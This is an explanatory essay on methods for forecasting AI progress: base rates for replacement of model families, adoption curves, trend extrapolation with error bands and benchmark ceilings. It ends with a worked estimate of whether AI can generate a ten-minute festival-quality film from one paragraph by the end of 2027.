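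If there is a known time scale, Caves offers a formula that can include it:

probability = 1 − exp(−(A/τ)^β × [((A + t)/A)^β − 1] / β)

Here τ is the typical time scale, and β sets how much weight it gets. As β approaches 0, the formula becomes Gott's rule. At β = 1, the yearly risk is constant, so past survival makes no difference. GANs led for about 2.7 years, from BigGAN's record to May 2021. If we use that as τ, the probability that diffusion loses its lead within two years rises from 26 percent near β = 0 to 38 percent at β = ½ and 52 percent at β = 1.

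### Estimating a rate from one replacement

However, the 2.7 years come from a single case, so the true rate is very uncertain. If diffusion keeps its lead through the end of 2026, image generation will have had one lasting change of leading model family in the eight and a quarter years since BigGAN. If such changes happen at random at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average time between them runs from about 18 months to more than 300 years. The corresponding probability of a change within two years runs from 74 percent down to under 1 percent.

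To get a single probability from this, a forecaster must first assume how likely different rates are. Treating all rates as equally likely, as Ord's model does, gives a two-year probability of 35 percent, while treating all orders of magnitude of the rate as equally likely gives about 20 percent. Neither assumption is obviously better.

Around 2022, a commenter on an internet forum similarly used the past pace of change to estimate when the basic design of neural networks would next change. Earlier waves of enthusiasm for machine learning had lasted 10 to 15 years. In the current wave, the transformer had arrived after about five years, and another five had passed since. At that pace, the commenter reasoned, the next big change was due. The commenter was wary of this argument, partly because transformers had come unusually quickly and were only one data point.

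Four years later, transformers are still the standard design. The second interval hadn't ended when the commenter wrote, so its length was only a minimum, and treating it as complete made the next change look overdue. By Gott's rule, a design that has led for five years has a 29 percent chance of losing its place in the next two. That chance is large enough to take seriously, but a change is still less likely than not.

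### How fast a new method spreads

Forecasts about use start where replacement ends, with a method that has begun to win. John Fisher and Robert Pry proposed the standard curve for this in 1971. If F is the new method's share, then

F / (1 − F) = e^(b(t − t₀))

where t₀ is the date at which the share reaches one half and b is the speed. The left side is the odds of the new method, and they grow by the same factor every year. Going from 10 to 90 percent means going from odds of 1/9 to odds of 9, an 81-fold rise, which takes ln 81 / b, or 4.39 / b years.

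Suppose a new method appears in 5 percent of papers on video generation one year and 20 percent the next (invented figures). The odds have grown by a factor of 4.75, so b is 1.56 and the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 2.8 years. The projected share for the following year is 54 percent, which supports a forecast of "more than half", but that forecast fails if the yearly factor drops from 4.75 to just below 4. Since early growth often slows, the forecast probably has no better than an even chance of being right.

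The growth rate of research on diffusion models slowed after 2023. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 128 conference papers on them in 2022, 757 in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. Someone who assumed that the growth rate from 2022 to 2023 would continue would have predicted about 4,500 papers for 2024, more than two and a half times the actual number.

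An S-curve fits the four counts well if the ceiling is about 2,200 papers a year, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent of that ceiling then takes about 2.3 years. With a ceiling of 3,000, the fit is worse and the climb takes 3.3 years on average. But nobody could have known the ceiling in 2023, when it would have been most useful. The counts also include work far from image generation, and they may have risen partly because the conferences grew. A forecast about the share of image-generation papers that use diffusion would need both the number that use it and the total.

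Fitting the curve also means assuming that the new method will replace the old one, which doesn't always happen. The same paper tracks neural radiance fields, a way of building 3D scenes from photographs. The number of papers on them at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, peaked at 31 in 2023 and then declined, possibly because researchers moved to diffusion. Within a year, a Fisher-Pry curve fitted to their rise would have been going up while the actual count went down.

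A method's popularity also gives little warning that it is about to be replaced. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision*, a 2019 survey that was later updated, found that the number of papers on GANs rose every year from 2014 to 2019. When its search ended on 10 June 2020, the 2020 count had passed the total for 2016. The diffusion model DDPM came out that same month.

*Technological Parasitism* (2019) lists a more basic weakness of the Fisher-Pry model, that technologies also interact in ways other than competition. In image generation, for example, many diffusion systems still use a discriminator somewhere in training, so a paper about one could count towards either diffusion or GANs. A forecaster should decide how to count such hybrids before fitting the model.

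### Projecting a measured trend

The obvious way to forecast from a series of measurements is to extend the trend, but it is hard to know how wide the range around the projection should be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out this range for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer.

They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Every year it moves by an average amount μ plus a random shock of typical size K, and the shocks don't cancel out later. From today's value y, the projection for τ years ahead and the scale of its error are

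projection = y + μτ

error scale = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate μ. The τ under the root comes from shocks piling up. The τ²/m is there because any mistake in μ is repeated every year. With few data points, the errors follow Student's t distribution, a bell curve with fat tails, with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using only the previous five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon about as predicted but were larger overall than the formula implied, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well. Using more history also improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Tests with up to 35 gave similar results, though only five technologies had records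 that long. People who extend AI trends often use only the most recent data, which this evidence suggests is a bad habit unless something has clearly changed.

In an invented example, the price of a picture of fixed quality has fallen by 40 percent a year over the past five years, and someone predicts that in three years it will be at most a tenth of today's price.

- The drift μ is ln 0.6, or −0.51. The central projection is 22 percent of today's price, so on the trend alone the forecast fails.
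- Five changes are too few for a good estimate of K. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also noisier, roughly K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|, which gives 0.41.
- The error scale is 0.41 × √(3 + 9/5), or 0.90.
- The price has to end up lower than the projection by ln(0.22/0.10), about 0.77, or 0.86 error scales. With four degrees of freedom, the probability of that is 22 percent.

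The 80 percent range runs from 30 to about 120 percent of today's price after one year, and from 5 to 86 percent after three. The probability depends heavily on K. Transistors got cheaper at almost the same rate with a K of only 0.24, and using that value would cut the probability from 22 to 11 percent. Allowing for runs of good and bad years would instead raise it to about 26 percent.

The same approach can estimate when one method will become cheaper than another, since the gap between their costs is also a trend with an error. Say a challenger costs four times as much as the leader, but its cost halves every year while the leader's falls by 20 percent. At those rates, their costs will be equal in almost three years. But with the same five changes and the same rule for K, the chance that the challenger is cheaper after two years is about a third.

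Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They could identify those 13 only by looking at the whole history. A forecaster with a young AI trend doesn't yet know whether it belongs with the 53 they kept or the 13 they dropped, so the true range should be somewhat wider. Farmer and Lafond also tested only costs, and a benchmark score behaves differently because it can't go above 100 percent.

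### Near a ceiling

Suppose a model's score on some test has risen from 60 to 80 percent in a year. A straight line reaches 100 percent next year and 120 the year after. An S-curve, which multiplies the odds by the same factor each year, gives 91 and then 97 percent.

That still assumes that a perfect score is possible. If the answer key is wrong on 8 percent of the questions, the ceiling is about 92 percent, and extrapolating from the same two scores gives 88 and then 91. A forecast of 95 percent within two years would then be impossible to meet, although it comes true if the ceiling is 100. The scores so far can't show which ceiling is right, but checking a sample of the failed questions by hand might.

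Near the bottom of the curve, the straight line instead projects too low. From scores of 2 and then 5 percent, it projects 11 percent after two more years, while the S-curve projects 26 percent. This is one reason forecasts for a new, hard benchmark can be much too low even when everyone has the right current score.

The error band should also be applied to the odds, because a symmetrical band in percentage points can go past 100. With a projection of 91 percent, a band of eleven points either way would do so. If the odds could instead be off by a factor of e (about 2.7) in either direction, the range runs from 80 to 97 percent.

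### Correcting for past errors

Similar forecasts may have missed before, mostly in one direction. In an online discussion of the first results from Steinhardt's contest, one participant argued that people should expect human-level AI sooner because the benchmark forecasts had all underestimated progress. Another replied that a few data points shouldn't change anyone's forecast much, because an earlier look at Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence of the opposite bias.

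A single surprise can justify a large shift in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent probability to a slow picture of progress, under which a jump like the one on MATH had a 1 percent chance, and 20 percent to a faster picture, under which it had a 20 percent chance. After the jump, the odds for the fast picture are (0.2 × 0.2) to (0.8 × 0.01), or 5 to 1, so its probability rises from 20 percent to 83 percent. Also, anyone who expects another surprise in the same direction should already have changed the forecast.

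But those likelihoods were invented, and forecasters rarely know the real ones. The MATH jump was also weaker evidence than it looked, because its timing was lucky and Hypermind limited how wide a forecast's range could be. This somewhat weakens the argument from surprise.

The average pace ratio (actual progress divided by expected progress) also depends heavily on which cases are included. For the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, it is about 1.1, using a geometric mean so that ratios of 2 and ½ cancel out. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 1.8, so those results alone don't justify any correction. Adding MMLU from 2022 raises the average to 1.2, and adding MATH as well raises it to 1.5, so MATH alone accounts for most of the apparent bias.

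A reasonable compromise is to apply part of the correction:

corrected progress = forecast progress × R^w, with w = n / (n + v)

R is the average pace ratio, n is the number of independent cases behind it, and v is the number of cases at which the forecaster would trust the record as much as the original forecast. Choosing v takes judgement, and so does choosing n, since benchmarks from the same year mostly share one cause. If the seven results above count as two independent cases, one for each year, and v is also 2, then w is ½ and the correction factor is √1.5, or about 1.2. A forecast gain of 10 points then becomes about 12, whereas applying the full ratio of 1.5 would have given 15.

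Mechanically correcting a forecast for past errors usually fails because forecasters have changed. By 2025 they knew about the earlier misses and had raised their forecasts, so multiplying those by the ratio from 2022 would correct for the same error twice. The record also has to cover the same kind of question, so a ratio from benchmarks doesn't apply to a forecast about public opinion.

### Three reference classes for one question

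The choice of reference class can matter more than any of these formulas. Take the question "Will another model family take the lead from diffusion in image generation by the end of 2028?" If a class has had n changes in T years of observation, a constant rate gives

probability within t years = 1 − e^(−nt/T)

The table applies this to three classes, each observed from BigGAN's record in September 2018 to the end of 2026, assuming nothing changes before then.

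| Reference class | Changes | Years of observation | Probability by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in which family holds the best ImageNet FID | 3 | 8¼ | 52% |
| Lasting changes of leading family in image generation | 1 | 8¼ | 22% |
| Lasting changes of leading training method in text and image generation | 1 | 16½ | 11% |

The first class counts each time the record passed between GANs and diffusion models: in May 2021, in February 2022 and again by December 2022. It has the most data and is the natural choice if "lead" means the best published score. But one of those changes lasted less than a year and hardly affected what people used.

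The second class matches what most people mean by the question. It contains one event, with all the uncertainty that brings.

The third class adds text to get more data. Leading text models have predicted the next piece from the previous ones throughout the period, so including them doubles the years of observation without adding a change of method. But text may be a different case, because researchers had good reasons to leave GANs, which were hard to train, and no comparable reason to leave a method that trains stably. A base rate can't show whether diffusion is more like GANs or language models in this respect, because that depends on what causes researchers to switch methods.

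Adding video and sound would add less evidence than it seems to. Diffusion spread to both after it succeeded with images, so counting the three switches to diffusion separately would count one event three times.

Part of the disagreement here is about the wording. If the resolution criteria require the new family to hold the lead for at least a year, the first class no longer applies and the answers range from 11 to 22 percent. Two careful people could still differ by a factor of two because they disagree about which cases are similar.

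By comparison, the choice of formula makes little difference. For the second class, Gott's rule gives 26 percent and the constant rate gives 22.

### Combining the answers

These rules use the same question, with the requirement that the new lead last a year.

1. Write the resolution criteria first, and choose the classes before calculating anything. It is very easy to drop a class because its answer looks wrong.
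2. Multiply when one event has to follow another. If a new method has a 26 percent chance of taking the lead in time, and a 50 percent chance of then reaching half of all papers by the deadline, the forecast about papers gets 13 percent. Putting the 26 percent straight into a forecast about use is a common mistake.
3. Average when two calculations answer the same question. For the two classes that remain, at 22 and 11 percent, the average is about 16. If one class is clearly closer to the case, give it more weight, and write down how much.
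4. Count the same evidence once. Gott's 26 percent and the constant rate's 22 rest on almost the same history, so averaging in both would give that history double weight. Trend projections have this problem too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared projections based on time with projections based on the total number of units produced. In the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between the two adds little confidence.
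5. Bring in current evidence as a change in the odds. ChatGPT's autoregressive image generator and one-step methods such as W-Flow are signs that diffusion has rivals. If a forecaster thinks such signs are twice as likely when a replacement is coming as when it isn't, the odds double and 16 percent becomes about 28. Someone who wants to go from 16 to 80 percent has to defend a factor of about 21.
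6. Correct for past errors at most once, and not at all if the forecast already allows for them.
7. Try the whole calculation on a past date. In June 2020 GANs had led for 21 months, so Gott's rule gave a 36 percent chance that they would lose the lead within a year. They lost it in eleven months. One success is weak support, but a method that had given 2 percent would need a good excuse.

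## A worked example: a short film from one paragraph of text

In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made two predictions about AI video on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave about an 80 percent chance that by the end of the year AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a four-minute video with at least two characters, a "somewhat-coherent" plot and no glaring visual faults. She also predicted that AI probably still couldn't turn one paragraph into a film of more than ten minutes that she would find hard to tell from the shorts that get into film festivals. This was one of five tasks she listed as probably still beyond AI by the deadline. She expected to be right about four of the five, which implies about a 20 percent chance that AI could make the longer film.

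With its deadline moved to 31 December 2027, the ten-minute film makes a good test of the whole procedure.

### Cotra's terms and her August review

Cotra let the AI spend about as much on computing as a person would charge for the same work. If nobody could run the test directly, she would rely on friends who understand current AI well. She was the only judge of whether a film could pass for a festival entry, and she says she is no film buff.

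Any film that met the harder standard would almost certainly meet the easier one too. So by her two numbers, if the four-minute video became possible in 2026, the ten-minute film had a one in four chance (20 divided by 80) of becoming possible the same year.

By her August review, also on Planned Obsolescence, she thought she had set the two thresholds too close together, because making four coherent minutes might be most of the difficulty. Start-ups were already advertising products that seemed to do this, but when she had language models search for the best examples, they found only simple scenes, such as fish swimming around. She thought the four-minute video was on track for the end of the year and wouldn't have been very surprised to see the ten-minute film as well. As of early December, nobody seems to have published a clear success at either.

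### Clip lengths since 2022

The table gives the date on which each developer announced its system and the longest clip that the model makes in a single pass.

| Announced | System | Developer | Longest clip | Sound | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Make-A-Video | Meta | About 5 seconds | No | Blurry, and shapes warp as they move |
| October 2022 | Imagen Video | Google | 5.3 seconds | No | Sharper, but objects still deform |
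| February 2024 | Sora | OpenAI | 60 seconds | No | Lifelike, but clothes change and objects vanish |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | Google | 8 seconds | Yes | Mostly steady within a clip, less so between clips |
| July 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 30 seconds | Yes | Better continuity between shots, according to ByteDance |
| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 15 seconds | Yes | Faces and clothing hold, but fast sport and complex physics go wrong |

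The last two rows draw on ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) and Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026).

Sora's minute of video looks out of place because it came from a demonstration. When OpenAI opened Sora to the public in December 2024, clips were limited to 20 seconds. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that characters in the demonstration changed their clothes and hair even in simple scenes, and that some walked into the ground and disappeared. *A Survey on Long Video Storytelling Generation* (Elmoghany, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best methods produced 5 to 16 seconds of video, and that characters and scenery became inconsistent in anything longer.

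Longer clips take more computation because the model has to keep the whole clip consistent. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* describes how Sora compresses a video, slices it into frames and divides those into small cubes, which the model then coordinates with one another. If a model compares every cube with every other, a clip 20 times as long takes 400 times as many comparisons. A product's limit on clip length therefore partly reflects how much computation the company is willing to pay for.

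The growth rate depends on the starting date, as it did for images. Clip length doubled about every 18 months from Imagen Video to Seedance 2.5, and every seven and a half months from Veo 3 to Seedance 2.5. From Sora's demonstration to Seedance 2.5, it fell by half. At the slower growth rate, clips would be about 57 seconds long at the end of 2027 and reach ten minutes in one pass in 2033. At the faster rate, they would be about two minutes and 20 seconds long at the end of 2027 and reach ten minutes in 2029. So if the forecast comes true by the end of 2027, it will almost certainly be because software joined many clips together.

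### Films that people edit

AI shorts longer than ten minutes existed before Cotra's forecast. Taylor-Watt's *AI Predictions for 2026 (Part 2)* mentions the 15-minute *Kira* from August 2025. Cotra's forecast requires AI to make such a film without a filmmaker.

Filmmakers still do a lot of the work, even on a film described as generated entirely with AI. Kobsik (2026), in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*, describes the director Neill Blomkamp's 13-minute *Nightborne* that way, but Movieplayer.it's *Film e Intelligenza Artificiale* reports that Blomkamp started from drawings by human artists and paid 32 people for the use of their faces and voices.

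The crime caper *The Cully Hill Boys*, made by the AI video company Higgsfield, runs for nearly two hours. According to Continental Wire's *Movies Just Got Cheap to Make. Good Ones Didn’t*, a screenwriter wrote the script, and the team generated the film in segments of about 30 seconds, each from a prompt of about 4,000 words that another AI had partly drafted. The team then regenerated the scenes repeatedly. At that rate, a ten-minute film would take about 20 segments and 80,000 words of prompts. Software that starts from one paragraph has to write nearly all of those words itself.

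It also has to choose between takes. The director Kévin Mendiboure made 3,229 generations and spent 242 hours on the short film *Catacombs*, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026). Google charges $0.07 per second for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, so that many generations would now cost about $3,400 even if each lasted 15 seconds. By Cotra's rule on budgets, the computing is probably affordable. The hard part is automating the judgement that went into those 242 hours.

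Continental Wire's *I Made a Short Film in Ten Days* reported the same in late 2026. Single images looked like shots from a film surprisingly quickly, but from one shot to the next a face got rounder, a pocket square appeared in a jacket, or objects in a room moved. Some faults remained after repeated attempts, and the six-minute film needed heavy editing.

### Films that software assembles

Several research groups are trying to hand that editing to an agent, a language model that plans the film and calls other models to make the pieces. *ViMax* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods for short clips have no narrative structure and no way to keep a character the same across scenes. *Co-Director* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that simple chains of models fail because each model works from its own separately written prompt, so one model's mistake spreads to the next.

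The system that comes closest to Cotra's task is described by Do, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A2RD*. It builds videos of one to ten minutes from segments made by Veo 3.1, in these steps:

1. A language model lists the characters and places in the story, and an image model draws a reference picture of each.
2. Before each segment, the agent looks up the most relevant earlier ones. Its memory holds written notes on how everything looks and where it stands, as well as key frames and the video itself.
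3. The agent decides how to make the segment. It can continue from the last frame, which looks natural but lets things outside the frame change. Or it can draw the final frame first and fill the gap, which holds things in place but may produce odd movement.
4. It generates the segment, checks it for errors and revises it.
5. It adds the result to its memory and moves on.

Do and colleagues report relative gains over earlier systems of up to 30 percent in consistency and 20 percent in narrative coherence, and human raters broadly agreed. A forecaster would find it more useful to know what share of the ten-minute videos had no glaring fault.

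Companies are moving the same way. In September, Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* presented agents that make long video stories without human help. In October, according to IT之家's *AI 长视频时代来临*, Higgsfield raised its video length limit from one minute to ten after connecting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can call outside tools such as 3D modelling. The claim is Higgsfield's own, and its example is tutorials for its YouTube channel, which don't need characters or a plot. Higgsfield (2026) still advertised 30-second scenes two weeks later, so the ten-minute videos are presumably joined clips.

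Small failure rates compound across joined clips, just as they do across the requirements of a long prompt. If 95 percent of 30-second segments have no glaring faults, and we again assume faults are independent, a four-minute video has a 66 percent chance of having none and a ten-minute film has a 36 percent chance. Making the ten-minute film from 8-second segments would take 75 of them, and at the same rate the chance would fall to 2 percent.

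An agent can also redo bad segments. Suppose each try at a segment has a 60 percent chance of coming out right, and the agent always recognises a bad one. With up to three tries per segment, 27 percent of ten-minute films succeed, and with up to five, 81 percent do. Real agents miss some faults, so progress in spotting errors may matter more to this forecast than progress in generating video.

### The measure and the starting point

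A fitting measure is the length of the longest video that software can make from one paragraph of text without anyone choosing takes or editing. The video must keep two characters recognisable, the story moving and the picture free of glaring faults. Nobody publishes this number, so the forecaster has to estimate it.

Seedance 2.5 makes 30 seconds of video in one pass, which is a reasonable minimum. Cotra's search in August turned up no four-minute example with a real plot, so four minutes is a rough maximum. ByteDance says users can make a video of several minutes by extending a clip several times, but a user who decides what happens in each extension is doing some of the directing. The calculation below starts from two minutes, though the true figure could easily be one or four. Its start date is early December 2026, which leaves 13 months.

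### The calculation

If the coherent length doubles every 12 months, a rate between the two growth rates for single clips, it will reach 4.2 minutes by the end of 2027, well short of ten minutes.

**Error.** Farmer and Lafond's rule for noisy trends gives an error scale of 0.64 in natural logarithms, taking the record since 2022 as four yearly changes. Their rule comes from the costs of other technologies, so this is a rough loan. Doubt about the starting point, a factor of two either way, adds 0.69. Together they make

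√(0.64² + 0.69²) = 0.94

On a log scale, ten minutes is ln(10/4.2), or about 0.86, above the projection of 4.2 minutes. That gap is 0.91 times the error scale. Under a fat-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance of reaching at least ten minutes is about 22 percent.

**Quality.** A coherent film can still be obviously artificial. The Guardian's review, as Continental Wire relays it, found that the characters in *Hell Grind*, Higgsfield's first feature, could show only one emotion per 15-second shot. A reviewer in TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’* thought a prize-winning AI trailer handled explosions well and dialogue poorly. But festival shorts vary widely in quality, and Cotra suspects that coherence is most of the problem. A 60 percent chance that a coherent film also passes as a festival entry lowers the estimate to 13 percent.

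Cotra's 20 percent forecast covered eleven and a half months. If the monthly chance stays the same, the chance over another 13 months is 22 percent. Her forecast already accounts for quality, so this figure needs no further discount.

**Average.** The two estimates, 13 and 22 percent, answer the same question by fairly different routes. Their average is about 18 percent.

**Evidence since January.** Agents that assemble long videos have improved a good deal since Cotra wrote, which favours the forecast. The lack of a clear four-minute success by December counts against it. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 seems fair. A larger factor would be hard to defend because the two-minute starting point already reflects some of that progress. The resulting probability is 24 percent.

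The next table changes one assumption at a time, with the error scale held at 0.94, and gives the final probability for each.

| Assumption | Value used | Less favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 2 minutes | 1 minute: 20% | 4 minutes: 32% |
| Doubling time | 12 months | 18 months: 22% | 7½ months: 29% |
| Chance that a coherent film passes | 60% | 30%: 20% | 90%: 28% |
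| Monthly chance from Cotra's forecast | 1.9% | Half as high: 17% | Twice as high: 35% |
| Factor for evidence since January | 1.5 | 1: 18% | 3: 39% |

The estimate is 7 percent with all the less favourable values and 73 percent with all the more favourable ones. It depends more on the two inputs that rest on judgement, Cotra's original number and the weight given to recent news, than on the measured trend in clip length. Someone impressed by this autumn's agents can reasonably say 40 percent, but going much higher requires changing several assumptions at once.

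### How earlier video forecasts did

In 2019 Metaculus asked a similar question, *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video*, which required only 256 by 256 pixels or better. When forecasting closed at the end of 2021, the median forecast from 74 forecasters was 29 January 2023, and the middle half of the distribution ran from June 2022 to December 2023. The question was still unresolved in August 2025.

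The crowd may have been nearly right about length and badly wrong about realism. In October 2022, three months before the median date, Google showed Phenaki, a model that made crude, low-resolution videos of about two minutes from a series of prompts. Compared with other models, the forecast looks far too early. Sora made only one minute of video in February 2024, and no model in the table above makes two minutes in a single pass. The question may also be unresolved just because nobody has judged it yet.

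If the question counts as a miss, the crowd expected a wait of 13 months from the closing date and at least 43 months passed, which gives a pace ratio of 0.3 or lower. A single case deserves little weight, and applying the same partial correction used for other past errors, with a weight of one third, lowers the probability of the ten-minute film only from 24 to 22 percent.

In a Scientific American article about a plan to bring Disney characters to Sora from early 2026, Tianwei Yin, who co-developed a video generator called CausVid, also predicted fast progress. He expected systems to generate five-minute videos more efficiently "by next year", which presumably meant 2026, and hour-long ones not long after. Single models haven't come close to that. Agents have made videos of that length, but he was describing an improvement in how models generate video, so it's debatable whether those videos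 count.

The best-known prediction market about AI films is Manifold's *will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie*. Traders there bet, mostly with play money, on whether AI will be able in early 2028 to make something like a two-hour crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars, roughly comparable to a big-budget film. They put the probability at 40 percent in February 2025, 38 percent in May 2025 and 26 percent in April 2026.

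Traders partly blamed the latest fall on OpenAI's announcement in March 2026 that it would close Sora. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* cites reports that the app was using $15 million of computing a day and had earned $1.4 million in total. But the price would have fallen anyway. If a 40 percent chance is spread evenly over the time from February 2025 to the start of 2028, about 37 percent should remain in May 2025 and 26 percent in April 2026. Those figures almost exactly match the market's prices, so the approaching deadline alone may explain the fall.

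By the same arithmetic, the market would stand at about 17 percent in early December. The ten-minute film is rightly higher, at 24 percent, because an AI that can make a good two-hour film can surely make a good ten-minute one, but the gap is too small. These two numbers imply that if the ten-minute film became possible in time, a full-length blockbuster would have about a 70 percent chance of doing so too. That is hard to believe when the blockbuster is twelve times as long and has to be much better.

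The market is probably too high, rather than 24 percent being too low. A Manifold trader that appears to be a bot put the chance at 12 to 15 percent in the spring. FutureSearch (2026), a company that makes forecasts with AI, called a full film "highly improbable" by the deadline, because long AI films so far have relied on thousands of manual generations and heavy editing. Still, the market is a mild reason to lean towards the upper half of the range for the ten-minute film.

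### Where the wording decides the outcome

A few words in the resolution criteria can move this forecast further than any assumption in the calculation.

| What the criteria allow | Probability by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| People may choose takes and edit | Already happened |
| Software plans and joins the clips, and Cotra judges the result | 24% |
| The same, but in a public test with strangers' prompts and a panel | About 12% |
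| One model makes the whole film in a single pass | About 2% |

The 12 percent reflects only a 50 percent chance that, if the technology works, a developer submits to such a test and passes it. The 2 percent comes from the trend in single clips, with the same discount for quality.

Traders in the Manifold market have argued about what "to a prompt" means. One asked whether a film would count if a coding agent scripted and edited all of it with the help of video models. Another thought it should, as long as a person needs only about 20 seconds of prompting for each new film, however much work went into building the system. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who had bet heavily on "no" was relying on Scott Alexander to read "high quality" and "to a prompt" strictly. Alexander's own bet on image generators shows how much can depend on interpretation, since two sets of judges scored the same pictures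 two points apart.

The standard of quality matters as much. Manifold's *will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie* is about a film no better than *The Room*, a famously bad drama, and stood at 68 percent in September 2024. A third market, Manifold's *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released?*, requires an AI script, no cameras, microphones or actors, and the quality of a Hollywood film that cost more than $100 million. A survey of 100 people can settle disputes.

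*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which opened in American cinemas on 4 December 2026, has visuals made entirely by AI. ČT24's *První celovečerní AI film v amerických kinech* reports that people wrote, voiced and edited it, so it would fail that third market's terms however good it looked. The Academy, which awards the Oscars, ruled that it isn't an animated film, because under Academy rules a person has to create the movement. The filmmakers plan to appeal.

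Cotra's wording also leaves three gaps. "Film festivals" could include the many small ones, and even festivals for AI films, where fitting in would be easy. She doesn't specify a genre. Movieplayer.it notes that *Nightborne*, a horror story, turns its characters' unnatural look into an advantage. A system could pass with surreal horror years before it could manage a quiet family drama. She also doesn't limit the number of attempts. If one in 20 of a system's films succeeds, someone who runs it 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success, but choosing that film is a form of human editing.

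A less ambiguous version could read as follows. By 31 December 2027, an AI system receives three one-paragraph prompts that its developers have not seen, each for a live-action drama with at least two characters. It makes one film longer than ten minutes from each prompt, on a budget of $5,000 per film. It may revise its work as often as the budget allows, without human intervention. Twenty viewers then watch each film alongside a human-made short of similar length from a named festival and say which one the AI made. The forecast comes true if no more than 14 of the 20 viewers answer correctly for at least one film. If all 20 were guessing, 15 or more would be right about 2 percent of the time.
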